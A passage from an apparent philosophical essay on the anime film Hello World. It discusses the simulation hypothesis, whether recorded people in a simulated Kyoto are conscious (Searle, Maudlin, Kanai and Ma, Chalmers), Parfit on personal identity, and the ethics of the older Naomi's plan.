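Wolpert leaves open whether our universe meets his assumptions. Mir Faizal and colleagues argue that it does not in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They start from results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They infer that no algorithm can reproduce all of physical reality, and conclude that our universe is "definitely not a simulation".

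*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that they have confused what a system can prove with what it can run. This looks right. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever die out, yet any laptop can work out the next step. Alltale has to run Kyoto, which it can do without proving every truth about the city.

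The astrophysicist Franco Vazza made a different objection, about energy. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he considers simulating the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case he finds that the energy or power needed is either physically impossible or astronomically large.

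A rough calculation for the Earth shows why. By Bekenstein's limit, an object with the Earth's mass and radius can hold at most about 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, erasing that many bits once would take at least 2.6 × 10⁵² joules, or about as much energy as converting the entire mass of 140,000 Suns would release.

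A simulation meant only to convince its inhabitants needs far less computing power. Bostrom estimated that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Kyoto's 1.4 million people would therefore need between 1.4 × 10²⁰ and 1.4 × 10²³. At the lower figure, about 140 supercomputers running at 10¹⁸ operations a second could simulate all their brains in real time. *Simulation Inferences* compares Bostrom's estimate for a whole world, 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in total, with the physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical limit for a one-kilogram computer. Even if Bostrom's estimate was 100,000 times too low, a computer at that limit could run millions of civilisations every second.

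Bostrom's and Vazza's estimates are so far apart because they include different things. Bostrom counts what brains do and assumes that the simulator can fill in the surroundings as people look at them, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. Vazza includes physical detail that nobody may ever inspect. His low-resolution case is the more serious challenge, because physicists do inspect neutrinos, and a simulator would have to give them consistent results. The recorded Kyoto presumably has physicists too, so Alltale would have to generate results for their experiments.

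*Vazza Overstates Constraints on Simulation* (2025) objects that Vazza can't know what physics the simulators have. Vazza largely concedes this, since his abstract allows that a universe with very different properties could simulate ours. The film makes this possibility easy to imagine, as nobody on the Moon mentions whether their physics matches Kyoto's.

Edge and Brown (2026) answered Vazza in a commentary on his paper, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, published in the same journal. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, which announced the reply, praises the calculations but says that they don't address Bostrom's basic premise. In a Mastodon post that April, Vazza joked that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and stood by his conclusion.

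## Whether the recorded people are real

The older Naomi tells the boy that his Kyoto is only data, and he acts as if that settled how its people may be treated. But the fact that they are data doesn't settle whether recorded people have experiences, whether the world around them is real, or whether a recorded person is the same person as the original. The answers to these questions can differ, since a recorded Ruri might feel everything the original Ruri felt and still be a different person.

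### Whether they feel anything

Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature pull away and worry about being hurt again. Brains have such states because of how their parts are organised, so anything organised in the same way should have them too. If Alltale runs an accurate emulation of Ruri's brain, a functionalist should say that she feels things.

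*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists a gradual replacement argument among the reasons for thinking that conscious computers are possible. Suppose a surgeon replaces Ruri's neurons one at a time with chips that answer every signal exactly as the old neurons did. Her behavior, including what she says about her experiences, would stay the same because it depends on the same signals. If her experiences had faded, she would have lost them without being able to notice. The philosopher David Chalmers, who developed this argument, finds that very hard to believe. But the argument relies on this outcome being implausible, not impossible, and it assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does.

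John Searle argued in 1980 that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us wet. He imagined a man working the valves of an enormous system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system gives sensible Chinese answers to Chinese questions, yet Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. He thought functionalists were copying the wrong thing, since the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but lack its power to cause understanding. Searle allowed that materials other than neurons might have this power, but denied that running a program could ever be enough. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends a similar view, arguing that a simulated subject is not a subject because even a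 flawless simulation of a storm gets nothing wet.

Lightning from the simulated storm in *Hello World* can't scorch anyone at the management centre, but it can strike Ruri, who is in the same simulation. Kanai and Ma (2026) make this reply about water in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, arguing that simulated water can float a simulated body and dissolve simulated salt inside its own domain. Searle could still say that the simulated girl has only simulated pain. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give a better reply in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which is that a simulated calculator does real sums. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of and addition doesn't, so the storm comparison works only if experience is more like wetness, which is what the two sides disagree about.

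The water pipes are less of a problem than they seem. Maudlin (1989) observes in *Computation and Consciousness* that if a man in a room worked through a program for toothache, nobody would expect his tooth to hurt. Any pain would belong to a separate subject. Likewise, nobody needs to suppose that Alltale feels what Ruri feels.

Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the kind of organisation each treats as critical: outward behaviour, computation, the system's own causal structure, the living body, or the body together with its surroundings. The recorded Ruri behaves like Ruri, and an accurate emulation would perform the same computations. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on physical causes and effects in the hardware, so she might still feel nothing, however good the program. Theories that require a living body raise the question of whether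 a simulated metabolism counts. Under the last kind of theory, she has a stronger case than a bare brain emulation would, because Alltale also gives her a body, a school and a city.

### A record and a running process

A file on a disk isn't doing anything, so on a functionalist view even a perfect file of Ruri's brain feels nothing. Replaying the file is a harder case, because then at least something is happening. Kanai and Ma's toy example makes the difference exact. A machine has two bits, *x* and *y*, and receives one bit of input, *u*, at each step:

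new *x* = *y*

new *y* = *x* ⊕ *u*

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, then *x* runs through 0, 0, 1, 0. A player that has stored this sequence can show the same values. But if the first input had been 0, the machine would have produced 0, 0, 0, 0, while the player would still show 0, 0, 1, 0.

Kanai and Ma build their test for a conscious simulation on such differences. Leaving out some detail, the central condition is

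*h*(Δ_brain(*s*, *a*)) = Δ_machine(*h*(*s*), *h*(*a*))

Here *s* is a state of the brain, *a* is anything that might happen to it, Δ gives the state that follows, and *h* translates from the brain to the machine. The equation must hold for everything that could have happened, not just for what did. The states must also be real working parts of the machine, which prevents a rock from counting as a mind under some contrived code for its molecules. A film of a brain and a wiring map on a disk both fail the test.

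The younger Naomi is clearly not just a replayed recording, since he responds to a visitor who isn't in the record. But his responses don't prove that he feels anything. A gigantic table could list the right output for every possible history of inputs, and it would depart from the record whenever he does. Kanai and Ma reject such a table because it has no inner parts that work as the brain's do. Synchronisation in the film is some evidence that the recorded people aren't tables, because it needs a recorded mind that matches a patient's, and a table of Ruri's outward behaviour would have no mind to match.

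### Maudlin's lazy machine

The contrast between replaying a program and running it depends on what the machine would have done in other circumstances, and Maudlin uses a thought experiment to question why that should matter. He imagines a clockwork computer called Klara that stores each bit in a water trough, which is either full or empty, and supposes that one particular run of a program gives Klara an experience. He then lays out the troughs in the order Klara visits them. A second machine, Olympia, needs only an arm that travels along the row, filling some troughs and emptying others. The arm makes every change that Klara made, but its movements don't depend on what the troughs contain, so Olympia is replaying the run.

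To turn the replay into a computation, Maudlin puts a float in each trough and chains it to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds at the matching step. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move, the block would come out and that copy would take over. Olympia now responds correctly to every possible input, so it is running the program. But on the original run no float moves, no copy starts, and the arm crosses the row as it did before.

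Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the experience.
2. Nothing has an experience unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. Experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time, so adding an idle object makes no difference.

The first claim implies that Olympia has the experience, and the second implies that the arm alone doesn't. But the third implies that either both have it or neither does, so the three claims can't all be true. Maudlin keeps the third and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can work.

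Maudlin's critics deny that Olympia computes in the sense that matters for consciousness. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, requires the input to be an active cause of what the machine does, and the water levels don't drive the arm. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Kanai and Ma require the parts that would respond to a change to be at work in the actual run too, which rules out the jammed copies. The drawback of these replies is that two machines with the same program may differ in whether they feel anything. That seems acceptable, because functionalists wanted minds to depend on how a system works, and Olympia's spare parts do nothing during the run.

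Before the older Naomi arrived, Kyoto presumably matched the record, so an observer could not have told whether Alltale was calculating the city or playing it back. Alltale already had the complete record, so it could have saved a great deal of computation by playing it back and calculating only once something changed. In that case, the people of Kyoto may have felt nothing until the older Naomi appeared at Fushimi Inari, and from then on remembered whole lives.

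### Whether their Kyoto is real

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their world. Chemistry rests on particles, and for all anyone knows, particles rest on computation. If physicists discovered that they do, people would conclude that tables are made of bits, not that tables don't exist. Tables would be just as real if a creator outside our space and time had set up the computation. Chalmers argues that to live in a simulation is to live in a world created this way, with computation beneath its physics.

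Words also get their meanings from the world in which people learn them. When the boy says "Kyoto", he means the city he grew up in, which is made of data, and he is right that he lives there. When the older Naomi visits, his words refer to the things of 2037, so he can truthfully say that the boy's city isn't what he calls Kyoto. His own city is also made of data, but that gives him no reason to stop believing that his hospital exists.

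Chalmers answers the objection that a simulated tree isn't a tree with two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate the physics of a world could have turned out to underlie the physics of a real one. The second is that if a computation can do that, it doesn't matter what carries it out or whether anybody meant it as a simulation. He adds the condition that the computation must be connected to somebody's experiences in the right way, so a simulation that nobody perceives is just a simulation.

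This condition matters for *Hello World* because the people of recorded Kyoto differ from Chalmers's main case, which is someone like Neo in *The Matrix*, who has a brain outside the simulation. They are more like Agent Smith, who is entirely computational, and in the 2003 paper Chalmers stays neutral on whether such beings are conscious. If the recorded people are not conscious, their Kyoto is not real by his test either, except perhaps while a visitor is looking at it.

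In his later book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers distinguishes several meanings of "real": that something exists, has effects, doesn't depend on anyone's mind, isn't an illusion and is a genuine example of its kind. The tree at the fireworks festival exists as data and can attract lightning. Whether it is a genuine tree depends on who is speaking, since the boy has never seen any other kind.

Some of the boy's beliefs may still be false. Chalmers mentions *The Thirteenth Floor*, a film in which only California is simulated and a driver heading for Nevada finds the road closed for repair. If Alltale simulates only Kyoto, Naomi may be wrong about Tokyo. He may also be wrong about his own past. On Chalmers's account, someone who came into being recently with a full set of memories has mostly true beliefs about the present but many false ones about the past. If Alltale started running the city in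 the spring of 2027, the childhood Naomi remembers happened to another boy.

### Who wakes up in 2037

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a scanner that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica, who remembers stepping into the scanner. Parfit thought that whether the replica is the traveller matters less than it seems to. In his view, what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect the replica to the traveller.

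By this standard, the Ruri who wakes in the hospital is the girl from the recorded Kyoto. She remembers the coached romance and the masked men, and she realises that the man holding her isn't the Naomi she knows. She is right, and not only because he is older. This man was once the boy whose life Alltale had recorded, so her Naomi wouldn't become him even if he lived another ten years.

The older Naomi might reply that the two Ruris share everything up to the spring of 2027. The months in which they differ are less than 2 percent of a sixteen-year-old's life, and Parfit held that psychological connections come in degrees. But each Ruri fell in love during those months. The comatose woman fell in love with a boy who had no manual to guide him, and the plan seems to replace her memories of that time with another girl's.

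Many philosophers reject Parfit's standard and hold that a person goes wherever her living brain or body goes. On their view, the patient is Ruri all along, and she wakes with three months of someone else's memories. This sounds better for the older Naomi, but he also removed the recorded girl from her own city, and on this view no part of her woke up in his. He therefore hasn't simply cured the woman he lost, whichever view is right.

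The two Naomis are a different case, because both are awake at once. In one version of Parfit's thought experiment, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he can talk to his replica on Mars while knowing he will die within days. Parfit thought dying this way, with a replica to carry on, was about as good as ordinary survival. The older Naomi can take little of this comfort from the boy, who has none of his memories of the past ten years. Buzz Magazine's critic similarly called the digital record a timestamped "clone" and noted that the two soon resemble each other only genetically. If a mind that matches the older Naomi's then wakes on the Moon, his death is much closer to the traveller's trip to Mars, though he doesn't know that when he accepts it.

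Parfit's account allows two Naomis to exist, because two people can each continue the same earlier life even though one person can't be identical to both. Kanai and Ma likewise count two systems with the same organisation as two instances of the conscious process, just as two similar brains belong to two people. The system's rule against a second Naomi is closer to a record-keeping rule, like a library's rule against giving two books the same catalogue number.

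### What the older Naomi does to them

He deceives the boy about the purpose of the plan, takes Ruri without asking her, and orders a reboot in which Alltale selects which parts of a populated city to keep. Windows on Worlds connects these actions to the idea that people may be "infinitely expendable" if they are merely data.

His plan fits badly with that thought. He wants the recorded girl's mind because it is good enough to be Ruri's mind in 2037, and it is odd to call the same mind worthless in 2027. Searle's view offers him a way out. The record might hold only the pattern of a mind, which feels nothing until a living brain takes it on, much as a score is silent until somebody plays it. That is consistent, but it would have to apply to him as well. When the masked men enter the hospital, he learns that he is a recorded person, and he can hardly conclude that he has never felt anything.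 He has to give up the idea that being recorded makes people expendable. (A viewer needn't accept the same proof, since a Naomi without feelings would behave identically.)

Even before that, he should have been more careful, because someone unsure whether the recorded people are conscious shouldn't reboot their city. Suppose he had given only a 1 percent chance that they were. With 1.4 million residents, the reboot would still endanger 14,000 conscious people on average, for the sake of one. And 1 percent looks low. Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative scores for current language models, which don't copy anybody's brain, run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They present this spread to show how much the assumptions matter, not as a measured range.

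His actions are partly defensible. If recorded people feel nothing, refusing to use them would leave a woman in a coma for the sake of data, and he has spent ten years trying to reach her and been injured several times. He also couldn't have asked Ruri's permission at the start, because a girl who knew the plan would no longer have matched the patient. But he could have asked after the lightning had gone. A minute's conversation would probably have changed her no more than the fight with the masked men just had. Presumably he didn't ask because she might have refused.

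### The calm boy and the girl as prize

Windows on Worlds calls it strange that the younger Naomi isn't particularly fazed to learn that his world isn't "real". Chalmers's work offers a decent reason for his calm. Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* presents life in a simulation as still perfectly meaningful. Naomi also still has everything he cared about before he learned the truth. But Chalmers admits that the view seemed counterintuitive to him at first, and Naomi, who is sixteen, reaches it remarkably quickly, probably just so that the story can move on to his training.

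The complaints about Ruri are harder to answer. ITP World calls her an underwritten character in the old damsel-in-distress tradition and finds it hard to credit her with any agency. Clements describes the plot as a duel between two rivals who both feel entitled to her attention, and thinks Nozaki's script prompts viewers to ask for whose benefit anyone is saving her. Windows on Worlds sees adolescent male wish fulfilment in the boy's new powers and romantic success, and concludes that Naomi's real task is to save himself twice over.

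Some of this is deliberate, since the older Naomi treats Ruri as a prize and the story punishes him for it. But the film spends little time on what she wants. She is blunt and stubborn in the library scenes, and then both Naomis spend the second half moving her from place to place.

The commenter at Lost in Anime who found Ruri's motives clearer after *Another World* also defends the film's ending, because it means that she "isn't just some damsel in distress". If the crow is her avatar, she has been directing the rescue since the bird stole the library book, and Naomi is the one lying unconscious while somebody else fights for him. This does reverse their roles, but only in the film's last moments, and much of the evidence for it is in a separate series. It also gives more agency to the adult Ruri than to the recorded girl, whom other people still abduct and bring home.

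This reading also raises an awkward question about the adult Ruri, because it means she wakes the man she loves with the help of a recorded person's mind, as the older Naomi tried to do. She behaves better than he did, since she helps the boy and sends the girl home, and the older Naomi offers his life freely. But he offers it to save the younger pair, and nobody has told him that there is a patient on the Moon.
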